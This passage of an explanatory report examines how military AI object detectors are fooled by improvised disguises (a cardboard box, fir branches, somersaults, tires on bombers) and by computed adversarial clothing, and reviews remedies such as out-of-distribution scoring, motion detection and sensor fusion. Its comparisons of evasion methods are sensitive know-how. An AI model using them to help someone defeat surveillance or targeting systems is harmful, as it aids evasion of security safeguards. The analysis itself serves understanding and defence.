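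RAND therefore recommended keeping a history of each object, however the software classifies it. A robot that did this would have recorded a cardboard box coming steadily closer. RAND also argued that a printed pattern would not fool radar. The later clothing that fooled visible-light and thermal detection shows that an opponent can defeat two sensors at once, though both were cameras.

RAND concluded overall that hiding objects with computed patterns is often impractical, and that ordinary concealment can be cheaper and more effective. The flights support the first claim for vehicles seen from above. They provide little evidence about a person a few meters from a camera on the ground, where the later clothing often worked. For cameras, the second claim is mostly a judgment, because the researchers did not fly over a Jeep under a net or a tarpaulin for comparison. They also studied only hiding,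 and left decoys, which create false alarms, for future work.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), by Michael Smith and Joe Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, repeats RAND's warning about academic attacks but cites RAND for it, so the paper is not independent evidence.

### The Marines' tricks compared with computed clothing

The table compares the two approaches. The entries for the Marines are estimates, since nobody has tested their tricks on a second detector.

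| | Somersaults | Cardboard box | Fir branches | Computed clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Material** | None | A large box | A small tree | Printed cloth or insulation |
| **Knowledge of the system** | That it learned from people walking | Almost none | Almost none | A copy of the detector or a good substitute |
| **Preparation** | Almost none | Minutes | Perhaps an hour | Hours of computing, then printing and sewing |
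| **Transfer to another detector** | Poor if it learned from varied postures | Good if it judges single images | Depends on distance and cover | 14 to 96 percent in Yan and colleagues' digital tests |
| **Conspicuous to a human** | Very | Mainly when it moves | Mainly when it moves | Yes, the person remains visible |

Computing a pattern requires someone with the right skills and a good idea of which detector the enemy uses, neither of which the Marines needed. These are harder to get than computing power. Hartnett and colleagues used one desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, and Wang and colleagues' full computation would take about 16 hours at the speed they report.

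Computed clothing also doesn't hide its wearer from a human guard, and may make the wearer stand out, since Yan and colleagues note that people easily notice many of these patterns. Restricting a pattern to practical designs can make it less effective against detectors, as *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found for vehicles. But this loss of effectiveness seems to be shrinking. In digital tests for *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), patterns in a few set color palettes still cut the average precision of several YOLO detectors by about 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

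The box also hides its occupants at any distance, which is an advantage when approaching from 300 meters away. Someone in computed clothing would first have to cross ground where the camera could recognize a person but not yet see the pattern clearly. However, the clothing leaves its wearer free to run, climb and use a weapon, which is difficult inside a box.

The Marines did know something about the robot, because they had spent six days with it and its training data included them. An enemy would rarely get that chance. This familiarity probably mattered most for the somersaults, which make sense only to someone who suspects that the robot has learned to recognize walking. Almost anyone would think of hiding in a box or behind branches. None of the published accounts describes the Marines testing their tricks beforehand, but they may have noticed during the week what the robot failed to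 detect.

A fairer test of improvised deception would give the same task to a second group that had never seen the robot. If that group did just as well, materials at hand would be enough, but if it failed, much of the Marines' success would be due to their six days with the robot.

### How long a trick keeps working

A trick loses much of its value once the other side knows about it. RAND's researchers estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, sending out the finished software update takes hours, and training people to work differently takes weeks. They argue that updating a model against one known attack is often trivial, so an attacker may get to use that attack only once.

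The estimate fits some of the Marines' tricks better than others. Developers could label footage of somersaults and retrain the detector fairly quickly. But if the detector judges each image separately, retraining would not help it find people hidden in a box. Developers would need to add software that compares images over time, which is a bigger job than an update. Either fix would take longer than the few minutes a squad needs to think of another disguise.

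Noticing the trick may take much longer than correcting for it. RAND calls the time needed "highly variable" and says it depends on luck, how often people check the system, and statistical warnings. DARPA's team found out immediately because the Marines walked, rolled or crept up and touched the robot. In combat, a squad might learn that the detector had missed someone only when it came under attack, and might never find out how the attackers had got so close. Decoys are easier to discover because a false alarm gives people a reason to look. RAND says the defender can then use the recorded examples for training.

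## Evidence from military systems in trials and in war

Military recognition systems have failed in snow, in jungle and from an unfamiliar viewing angle when no enemy was trying to fool them. Deliberate deception is harder to document because armies have reasons not to reveal which tricks work. Many wartime tricks have to fool both a person and a machine.

### Failures without an opponent

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well under perfect conditions, when its data came from a sensor searching at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. On that data it was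 right "maybe about 25 percent of the time," but its confidence was 90 percent.

Simpson did not say whether the missiles stood upright or lay flat on their launchers. If they were upright, the change of angle would have made them look much shorter. An upright ten-meter missile appears about seven meters long to a camera looking down at 45 degrees, but less than one meter long to a camera five degrees from vertical. The sensor and the number of missiles also changed, so the test can't show how much the angle mattered.

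If a program's 90 percent confidence is justified, about 10 of every 100 answers will be wrong, but in this test about 75 were. Raising the threshold might not have helped much, because the wrong answers came with high confidence. The Marines' robot seems to have failed differently, by reporting nothing. Simpson's case may be worse for an operator, because a high confidence score is a reason to believe the wrong answer.

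Nobody had tried to deceive the program, and Simpson blamed the training data. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions," but Defense One describes an experiment with a second source of data, not use in the field.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness arises when training data contain too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Developers of driverless cars can fill such gaps by filming more pedestrians, but a military may have huge amounts of overhead imagery and little else. It can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side.

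The best-known accuracy figures for a system in use come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its software searches drone and satellite images for objects such as vehicles. In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, the software picked out a decommissioned tank and soldiers confirmed the choice, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

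Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time. Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in snow.

The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson later wrote a book about the project. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

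The Philippine case differs from the somersaults because people presumably walked in much the same way in both countries. The models must therefore have depended partly on the background, like the networks that recognized cows by the grass around them. This means a detector can miss someone walking upright in plain view. But "success rate" could mean the share of people found or the share of alerts that were correct, and a change of scenery can affect one much more than the other.

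The damaged tanks have unfamiliar shapes, and the correct label for them depends on the software's purpose. An analyst counting losses wants the software to detect a wrecked tank, while a gunner choosing the next target wants it to ignore the wreck. Training on more pictures of wrecks would help with the unfamiliar shapes, but someone would still have to decide how to label the pictures.

In an article in *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), a collection from West Point's Modern War Institute, Jules Hurst argues that machine-learning systems are reliable only when conditions in use match those in training, and that training must include every variation users expect to meet. This describes the Air Force and Maven cases well, but it is too strong as a claim about all detectors, since by late 2026 broadly trained models could find people in most acrobatic postures. Hurst's evidence also includes Alcorn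 and colleagues' result with rotated school buses, so the article does not independently support that result.

### What the military has published since

The figures from 2021 and 2024 are now out of date. The Pentagon has greatly expanded Maven, but most of what it and its contractors have published is about speed.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 account from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how Maven's software now combines feeds from many sensors on one map and draws a yellow box around each potential target. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003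 invasion of Iraq.

The CSIS account includes no figure for how often the software recognizes an object correctly. The Bloomberg numbers therefore still appear to be the latest public comparison of Maven with human analysts, though they are for models the Pentagon has probably replaced.

CSIS argues that the system can speed up targeting without losing rigor, because people still check what the software has labeled. But according to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. If 20 people each worked 12 hours to review 5,000 targets in a day, they would have less than three minutes for each one. That may be plenty of time to check a tank on an open road, but not a vehicle under a net or a building whose use has changed.

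The US Army has also worked with DARPA since 2019 on software that lets a squad's small drone search an area by itself and report what it finds. A squad leader who tried it in California calls it "a game changer" in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025). The Army had not yet issued the software to troops. Its article includes no error rates and no test against people who were hiding, which is fairly typical of the information outsiders get about such systems.

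### Tires on Russian bombers

In late August 2023, satellite photographs showed car tires on the wings and fuselages of bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukrainian long-range drones had repeatedly attacked the base. Photographs of other aircraft covered in tires appeared later.

Some observers thought the tires on Russia's bombers were meant to protect them from explosions. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires to Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested they might instead break up the aircraft's infrared signature to confuse cruise missiles. Some missiles use an infrared camera to compare what is ahead with stored images of the target as they approach. Jamming their radio signals does not stop this. Ukraine had received British and French missiles with such seekers, and reportedly had a version of its own Neptune missile with one.

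A year later, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tires as an example in a public discussion. If someone puts tires on a plane's wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented the remark as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose.

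Moore's remark is good evidence that the trick can work on some recognition software, but weaker evidence about the war. He gave no miss rate and named no missile that had failed to find its target, and Central Command is responsible for the Middle East, not Ukraine. Software that searches satellite images for planes also performs a different task from a seeker that is given its target's approximate location.

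The tires were meant to deceive a machine, and it is not publicly known whether they did. They didn't deceive human analysts, who could tell from the early, blurry satellite images that the objects underneath were bombers, even though they couldn't tell what the coverings were made of.

The tires are therefore the closest wartime parallel to the fir tree. Both break up a familiar outline with cheap material, and neither requires a copy of the enemy's software. The Russians may have known more about the system they faced than the Marines did, since Ukraine's foreign missiles were well-known models, but laying tires on a wing requires only a general idea of how image matching works.

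Moore was mainly concerned with how slowly militaries respond. In Moore's example, a team spends six months adapting a model to the tires, and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. Suppose an enemy changes its disguise every 30 days. A team that can label new images and retrain its model in three days will have an up-to-date model 90 percent of the time, while a team that needs six months will never have one. RAND estimated in 2022 that a fix would take days to weeks, which is between these two cases, but that estimate leaves out the time needed to notice the change.

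Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and at least one outline of a submarine at a naval base. A painted bomber is meant to cause a false alarm, whereas the tires are meant to cause a miss. The painting has no height and casts no shadow, so a careful analyst with a sharp image should recognize it, but a seeker that matches only outlines might not.

General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, warned in 2024 that simple decoys would be a waste of money against advanced algorithms. In his view, an inflatable F-35 would fool nobody unless it also imitated a real aircraft's signals and daily routine. This can be consistent with Moore's example because hiding and faking are different tasks. A disguise can cause a miss by removing only the evidence that one particular system relies on, while a decoy has to supply convincing evidence to every sensor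 that checks it. Simple tricks should therefore work better for hiding than for faking, at least against an enemy with several kinds of sensor, but neither officer offered test results.

### Hiding from drones in Ukraine

Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have used nets, dummy vehicles and cloaks that block body heat to protect themselves from drones. This improvised or inexpensive deception is on a much larger scale than in DARPA's contest, but it provides only limited evidence about AI because a person often watches the drone's video.

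Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times in 2026 said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator. A representative of one of them, Aero Center, said this was to keep civilians from being hit. Software may still search the video for targets or steer the drone during its last few hundred meters. Which of these jobs the software does determines what a disguise has to achieve:

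| Who finds the target | Who approves the strike | Who must be fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot watching video | Pilot | The pilot |
| Software | Pilot | Either one |
| Pilot, with software steering at the end | Pilot | The pilot beforehand, or the software during the approach |
| Software | Software | The software |

A cloak that hides someone from a human pilot is evidence about human eyesight and thermal cameras. A disguise can resemble the Marines' tricks only when software does the searching or steering, and wartime videos rarely establish whether software or a person was doing so.

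Thermal cloaks also have a physical weakness. Many work by reflecting heat radiation instead of giving it off, so a camera looking down at one partly sees a reflection of the sky. Let e be the fraction of heat radiation that the material emits compared with a perfect emitter. With temperatures measured from absolute zero, the cloak's apparent temperature is roughly

apparent temperature⁴ ≈ e × (cloak temperature)⁴ + (1 − e) × (sky temperature)⁴

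Suppose the cloak is at 10°C, e is 0.3, and a clear night sky has an apparent temperature of −40°C. The cloak then appears to be at about −22°C. On ground at 5°C, it shows up as a dark, very cold patch, and a pilot will probably investigate if it moves. Under a warm cloudy sky, or beneath trees, the same cloak might match its surroundings well. An insulating cloak avoids the reflection, but the wearer's heat builds up inside and escapes at the openings.

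A cold patch might fool a detector even when it attracts a person's attention. Software that has learned to recognize people as warm shapes could give the patch a low score, just as the traffic circle robot might have given a somersault a low score. The laboratory trial of insulated clothing gives some support for this, since even randomly placed insulation made a thermal detector miss more people. But nobody in that trial was hiding from a drone, and most of the wearers' bodies remained warm. A cloak that worked or failed against one operator in Ukraine might therefore have had the opposite result against an automated detector.

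Battlefield reports are poor evidence about success rates because of who makes them. Suppose 100 crews cover their vehicles, the covers make no difference, and drones destroy 40 of the vehicles. The 60 surviving crews may well credit the covers, while the drone units post 40 videos of direct hits on covered vehicles. Someone who saw only one of these sets of reports would conclude that covers always work or that they never do, depending on the set.

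Measuring the effect of the covers would require data on similar vehicles without covers in the same place and week. If drones destroyed 40 out of 100 covered vehicles, the covers halved the losses if 80 out of 100 uncovered vehicles were destroyed, but were useless if only 40 were. Armies may have such records, but publishing them would show the enemy which disguises to look for. Manufacturers, by contrast, have an incentive to advertise a drone's best strikes and leave out its failures, such as circling a dummy.

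The same problem affects decoys, although their successes are easier to confirm than successful hiding. When a drone hits a dummy gun, the side that built the dummy can prove the hit with a photograph of the wreckage, but the photograph doesn't show whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The War Zone judged in 2024 that Ukraine had used physical decoys more than Russia had, which makes Ukrainian successes more numerous but doesn't show how many dummies Russian crews recognized and ignored.

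### The Fort Knox demonstration

DARPA has continued to test robots that look for enemies. Its RACER program began as an effort to build vehicles that drive themselves quickly over rough ground. The program was nearly over in January 2026, according to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026). On October 15, 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky.

*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a test in which an operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent four robots to investigate. One climbed a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a potential target and stopped. Two more moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away.

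The vehicles sent everything they detected to the operator, who decided how to respond. 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, says that the leading vehicle carried a drone that could inspect a target or deliver explosives. DARPA's Jason Gregory said the robots did all the moving and detecting themselves but would not fire until a human gave the order. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also quotes DARPA's rule that a person must approve any engagement.

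US European Command had asked for the demonstration to learn whether robots could operate ahead of troops and give early warning, which is close to what DARPA wanted from Squad X a decade earlier. The published accounts describe simulated threats but mention no attempts to deceive the vehicles, such as camouflage, decoys or soldiers ordered to evade detection. They also don't report how many targets the vehicles missed or how many false alarms they raised. The demonstration therefore provides evidence that the vehicles, the satellite images and the operator can work together, but almost none about whether a person could still evade detection with a cardboard box.

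The satellite images may have made detection easier. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of targets and 1 percent of other objects. If only one object in 1,000 is a target, about 8 percent of the objects it flags will be targets. If satellite images narrow the search to places where one object in ten is a target, that share rises to about 91 percent. With so few false alarms, developers could lower the detection threshold to catch more people in odd postures or behind branches. But an enemy who makes the satellite images misleading, for example with a painted bomber, can send the robots to the wrong place.

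As in Squad X, human review helps only with false alarms, unless the operator is also watching the live video and can spot a target the vehicle missed.

An exercise with a live opponent would be more informative. In November 2025, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy in training at Fort Irwin in California, used RACER vehicles as long-range scouts. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* describes this as a live contest between two forces, so the other side had a reason to hide. If the Army recorded every soldier's position and compared it with the scouts' reports, it could calculate how often the scouts missed soldiers who were trying to hide. DARPA planned further tests in December 2026 to collect soldiers' opinions of the Fort Knox system.

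### Whether AI favors hiding or finding

Military officers have predicted for decades that sensors would soon make it impossible to hide. Around 2000, Admiral Bill Owens expected US commanders to be able to see everything of military importance in a combat zone. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary that first appeared in War on the Rocks, notes that this had not happened two decades later. It argues that misdirection technologies were winning instead, and that deception might be AI's most important military use.

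The failed predictions support this only in part. Commanders may have failed to see everything because enemies deceived them, but they may also have had too few sensors or too few people to look at the pictures. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Software can greatly reduce the shortage of analysts even if it is easy to fool.

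RAND returned to the subject in a 2026 report. It divides warfare into four contests, including one between hiding and finding, and preliminarily assesses how AI could affect each, according to MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. The report treats the question as open and recommends also using AI for deception. It examines what happens when AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck, according to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable*.

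A rough calculation shows why that bottleneck matters so much for finding tanks. Suppose analysts have time to examine only 5 percent of the images they receive, and that they and the software recognize tanks at the rates Bloomberg reported. The 5 percent figure and the last row of the table are invented.

| Who searches the images | Share of images examined | Tanks recognized in those images | Share of all tanks found |
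|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 5% | 84% | 4% |
| Software, ordinary conditions | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Software, snow | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Software, against a disguise that fools it nine times in ten | 100% | 6% | 6% |

Software that is much worse than a person at spotting tanks in a single image can still find far more of them, because it checks every image. Even in snow, it finds about seven times as many as the analysts do without it. This is a good reason for a military to keep using a detector even after someone has fooled it with a cardboard box.

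The last row is the reason for caution, since a good disguise removes nearly all of the software's advantage. The table's figures also hold only if the enemy can't make the software report things that aren't there. If dummies produce thousands of false alarms, analysts have to spend their limited time checking them, and the original shortage returns. The calculation also fits a satellite survey much better than a squad's sentry robot, because missing four tanks in ten may be acceptable in a survey of a whole region, but a robot on guard may have only one intruder to catch.

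AI can also help the side that is hiding. It can test disguises against copies of common detectors, as the designers of computed clothing do, and it could help dummies imitate the signals and routines that Allvin described. The side that is searching can use AI to compare many sources of data, which makes a consistent disguise harder to maintain. Maven used 179 sources in the Middle East in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, and now uses more. A bomber crew has to consider satellites, radar, intercepted radio traffic and people with telephones near the runway, whereas the Marine in a cardboard box had to evade only one robot.

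## Tests of remedies

More varied training data would probably have let DARPA's robot detect the somersaulting Marines, and might have helped it detect the one disguised as a fir tree. It would have done little to help the robot detect the Marines under the cardboard box. For that, the robot needed to detect movement or carry a sensor that works through cardboard. Researchers have tested remedies of each kind, and nearly all of them cause more false alarms, cost more money or need more computing power.

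### Broader training data

Developers can add the missing cases to the training data. Filming real people in hundreds of postures is slow, so many researchers generate the pictures instead. With US Army funding, Shen, Lee and colleagues did this for detectors that look for people in images taken from drones, in *Diversifying Human Pose in Synthetic Data for Aerial-view Human Detection* (2024). They started with computer-drawn people in only three poses. One program, trained on recordings of real people, produced 1,000 new poses, and another redrew the figures in them. The second program could make only small changes reliably, so it moved each figure to its final pose in up to three steps. The researchers discarded nearly half of the results because the body had come out wrong, which left 17,714 pictures. They also placed some figures partly behind others.

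They then trained detectors on these pictures and 20 real drone photographs. The table gives average precision from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps the true rectangle by at least half.

| Training method | Test photographs | Real photographs only | With the original drawn people | With the new poses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn people first, then real ones | VisDrone | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
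| Drawn people first, then real ones | Okutama-Action | 14.5 | 17.2 | 34.7 |
| Drawn people first, then real ones | ICG | 1.9 | 23.7 | 28.8 |
| Drawn people added in stages | VisDrone | 2.3 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Drawn people added in stages | Okutama-Action | 14.5 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Drawn people added in stages | ICG | 1.9 | 33.7 | 26.1 |

The 20 real photographs came from VisDrone, so the other two collections test the detector on unfamiliar scenes. The new poses helped most on Okutama-Action, one of those two, where they doubled the score under the simpler training method. On VisDrone and Okutama-Action, they still helped when the researchers kept the number of drawn pictures the same, so the gain came from variety and not just from more data.

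On ICG, however, the staged method did worse with the new poses. The method tends to select drawn pictures that resemble the real training photographs, which show people at an angle, whereas the ICG photographs were taken from directly overhead. A broader collection therefore helps only if the training procedure uses the relevant parts of it. The scores are very low because 20 photographs are far too few to train a usable detector. They show the direction of the effect, but not how well a squad's robot would perform.

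Adding partly hidden people raised the VisDrone score from 3.0 to 4.0 under the simpler method. But these people were hidden behind other people, not behind branches or inside boxes.

The gains are also limited, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, because the program that generates poses can produce only the kinds it was trained on. Someone still has to record a wide enough range of human movement, and any posture left out may remain a weakness, as lying down did in the earlier experiment.

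Generated images may be most useful to a military that has few real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, describes image generators that improved the detection of military vehicles using only a handful of real examples. A team could use the same approach to generate thousands of images of Marines behind branches. Training a detector on these images should help at close range, where part of the person is visible.

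An easier step is to keep useful pictures that automatic labeling now discards. Agarwal and colleagues found that it discards many crouching workers, and they recommend keeping a person's rectangle for detector training even when the software can't locate the joints. They have not yet tested whether this improves detection, or whether training on their computer-drawn construction scenes does.

Broader training can also cost false alarms, as it did for the YOLO detector that Cao retrained on yoga poses and other hard cases.

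### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Developers can't foresee every trick, but they can add software that measures how much an input resembles the training data and alerts an operator when it doesn't. This is out-of-distribution detection. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a widely used score for this, called energy:

energy(x) = −T × log(e^(f₁(x)/T) + e^(f₂(x)/T) + … + e^(f_K(x)/T))

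Here f₁(x) to f_K(x) are the network's raw outputs for its K classes, before it converts them into probabilities, and T is a constant, often 1. Training lowers the energy of familiar examples, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The developer chooses a cutoff that accepts most familiar inputs, commonly 95 percent of them, and flags any input whose energy is above the cutoff.

Energy can distinguish familiar inputs from strange ones even when ordinary confidence is the same for both. Suppose a network has two outputs, "person" and "background", which are 10 and 2 for a walking Marine and 5 and −3 for something strange. Ordinary confidence depends only on the gap between the outputs, which is 8 both times, so the network is 99.97 percent confident in each case. The energies are about −10 and −5, so a cutoff can separate them. Liu and colleagues found a similar case in a network trained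 on animals and vehicles. It was 99 percent confident about a picture of a house number, but the energy was −7.1, compared with −11.2 for a familiar picture.

With the cutoff set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures, ordinary confidence scores also accepted an average of 51 percent of unfamiliar ones across six test collections, while energy scores accepted 33 percent. These tests used whole pictures. Object detection is harder because the software has to judge each rectangle separately.

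Another approach uses the Mahalanobis distance. The software averages the network's internal description of each class over the training data, then measures how far a new object's description is from the nearest average, relative to the normal spread. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) improves on this with a method called PLUM, which uses an earlier layer of the network, before the parts built only for the known classes. PLUM also compares each object only with familiar objects of similar size, and treats objects cut off by the edge of the picture separately.

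| Scoring method | Unfamiliar objects accepted, detector trained on everyday photographs | Unfamiliar objects accepted, detector trained on driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 57% | 60% |
| Older Mahalanobis method | 97% | 57% |
| PLUM | 44% | 24% |

In each case, the cutoff accepted 95 percent of familiar objects, and the unfamiliar objects came from the COCO photographs. PLUM did much better than the older scores, but it still accepted a quarter to nearly half of the unfamiliar objects.

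The comparison by size matters for a guard robot because the image of a Marine approaching from 300 meters grows from a few pixels to the full height of the picture. In the driving scenes, a single cutoff for all sizes wrongly flagged between zero and 37 percent of familiar objects, depending on their size and whether the edge of the picture cut them off. With PLUM, the share stayed between about 3 and 6 percent.

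These results cover only objects that the detector has already marked, because a scoring method never receives the ones it ignores (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, *FindMeIfYouCan*, 2025). In one standard test collection, a detector marked nothing in 59 percent of the pictures, and the usual benchmark figures leave those pictures out. When the researchers counted every labeled unknown object, the systems correctly found about 14 percent of those that resembled the known classes, such as a zebra for a detector trained to recognize horses, and 3 to 9 percent of the least similar ones.

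This is a serious problem in the traffic circle case. In the invented example at the start, a somersaulting Marine scored 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50. The system would have discarded the detection before any software could check whether it looked strange. Lowering the first threshold would pass more candidates along, as Montoya and colleagues suggest, but most would be background.

A detector may also fail to learn the features that would make something look unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart. When the researchers used the distance method to pick out pictures of dogs, it ranked a dog as less familiar than a known object only 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The network's training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from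 dogs, so it represented them in nearly the same way. Li and colleagues argue that larger networks and more data don't remove this problem. A detector trained only to separate people from background is even less likely to learn the features that set an unfamiliar object apart.

Plain cardboard boxes and fir trees are familiar objects. If the training pictures contained them in the background, a perfect familiarity score would be high for both, because the odd thing about them was how they moved. Of the three tricks, only the somersault looks unusual in a single picture.

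### Detecting anything that moves

A simpler system could ignore what things look like and report whatever moves. The standard technique, background subtraction, compares each frame with a stored picture of the empty scene. *Data collection from highways* (2026), which uses it to count vehicles, describes a version that starts with the first frame as the background and keeps adjusting it:

new background = (1 − a) × old background + a × current frame

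The fraction a is small, so the background changes slowly. The software blurs each frame to remove camera noise, which would otherwise look like small moving objects. It then subtracts the background and keeps only the pixels whose difference exceeds a set threshold. The threshold should remove the faint residue left by changes in light and focus.

A somersaulting Marine or a walking tree would stand out at once. The box is harder to detect because it can move slowly. If a is 0.01 and the camera takes ten frames a second, a new object fades halfway into the background in about seven seconds. A box that stands still for a minute fades almost completely. When the box creeps straight toward the camera, only a thin strip along its edges changes, and the blurring might erase that too.

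A much smaller value of a fixes this. At 0.0001, a new object takes almost 12 minutes to fade halfway, so a box that has moved several meters stays visible, but every parked car and shifted shadow does too.

*Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* (Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2022) lists other weaknesses of background subtraction, including moving backgrounds and camouflage. It also describes subtracting consecutive frames, which needs no stored background but can leave holes in an object. A plain cardboard surface looks the same from one frame to the next, so this method would mostly detect the box's edges.

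Civilian security engineers have long expected intruders to do more than walk. The UK Home Office published a test collection in which people walk, run, crawl or roll toward a fence, sometimes carrying a ladder. It covers day and night, rain, snow and fog, with distractions such as foxes, bats, insects and windblown litter. A developer who tunes a system to ignore drifting paper and plastic might also make it ignore cardboard, and so miss a person hidden in a box.

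When such a system detects an intrusion, it sends a short video to a guard, who decides whether the alarm is real. This review should work well against the Marines' tricks, because nearly anyone who saw a fir tree crossing a road would know the alarm was real. However, the number of videos makes the review difficult.

Suppose 6,000 harmless objects and one intruder move past a guard post in a month. If the system flags 5 percent of harmless objects, the guard gets 300 false alarms. If it flags 0.1 percent, the guard gets six. But a stricter cutoff also makes the system more likely to miss the intruder. The last column below shows how often a familiarity score as good as PLUM's on driving scenes would flag an unfamiliar object, assuming that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width.

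| Harmless objects flagged | False alarms a month | Chance of flagging the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 76% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 23% |

The figure for 5 percent matches what Lee and colleagues measured, and the other two are extrapolations. The calculation assumes that the intruder looks unfamiliar, so it overstates how well the remedy would work against the box and the tree.

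The middle row is close to what US nuclear plants have to aim for. According to Horowitz (2026), in *Topical Report for DMA*, regulators recommend no more than one nuisance alarm (one with a harmless cause, such as an animal) per zone per day. They also want at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a person weighing 35 kilograms or more who walks, runs, crawls, jumps or rolls across the perimeter. In this example, scores based on appearance fall well short of meeting both goals at once, so a guard system needs better evidence about each moving object.

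One source of such evidence is the path a moving object takes. Leaves blow back and forth, and rain produces alarms all over the scene, but an intruder usually keeps coming closer. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, and the company Management Sciences developed Deliberate Motion Analytics, software that combines the outputs of several sensors to detect purposeful movement. In one test during a rainstorm, radar and video produced about 5,000 alarms in a day, while the combined system produced no nuisance alarms, according to slides from Sandia (2023).

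In principle, this remedy best fits all three tricks, because a person, a box and a tree that cover 300 meters toward the robot all follow a suspicious path. But the sensors must produce enough detections to form a path, and they might not if a box moves for a few seconds and then waits for several minutes.

The tests are also weaker evidence about rolling intruders than the regulators' wording suggests. Guidance allows a plant to demonstrate the 90 percent rate with 30 detections in 30 attempts, since a system that caught exactly 90 percent would do that only 4 percent of the time. But Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, replaced rolling and jumping people with a 12-inch aluminum sphere dragged through the detection zone. The sphere reflects less radar than even a person crawling on their belly, so it is a demanding test for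 radar, but it does not test whether the video software would recognize a rolling person, the weakness the Marines apparently exploited.

### Combining sensors

A robot with several kinds of sensor can catch intruders that any one of them would miss. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each miss 30 percent of intruders and each flag 1 percent of harmless objects, with independent errors. Using the same 6,000 harmless objects a month:

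| Rule | Intruders missed | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor alone | 30% | 60 |
| Alert if at least one detects something | 9% | 119 |
| Alert only if both do | 51% | Fewer than 1 |

Sounding an alarm when either detector fires misses only 9 percent of intruders (0.3 × 0.3), but it produces almost twice as many false alarms. Requiring both to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses half the intruders. Sandia's software is meant to avoid this trade-off by switching between the two rules according to the circumstances.

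Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if a miss by one sensor makes a miss by the other no more likely. In general:

chance that both miss = chance that the camera misses × chance that the thermal sensor misses, given that the camera has missed

Suppose each sensor misses 30 percent of intruders overall, and a quarter of intruders use a cover that always defeats both. Each sensor then misses about 6.7 percent of the remaining intruders, and the two together miss just over 25 percent of all intruders instead of 9 percent. Adding the thermal sensor barely helps, even though each sensor's individual miss rate is still 30 percent.

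A closed cardboard box is that kind of cover, and it also stops a lidar's laser pulses. A dense screen of fir branches gives some of the same protection, and clothing can also work. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* describes outfits that evaded paired visible and thermal cameras. The outfits used separate areas of material for each camera so that neither pattern weakened the other.

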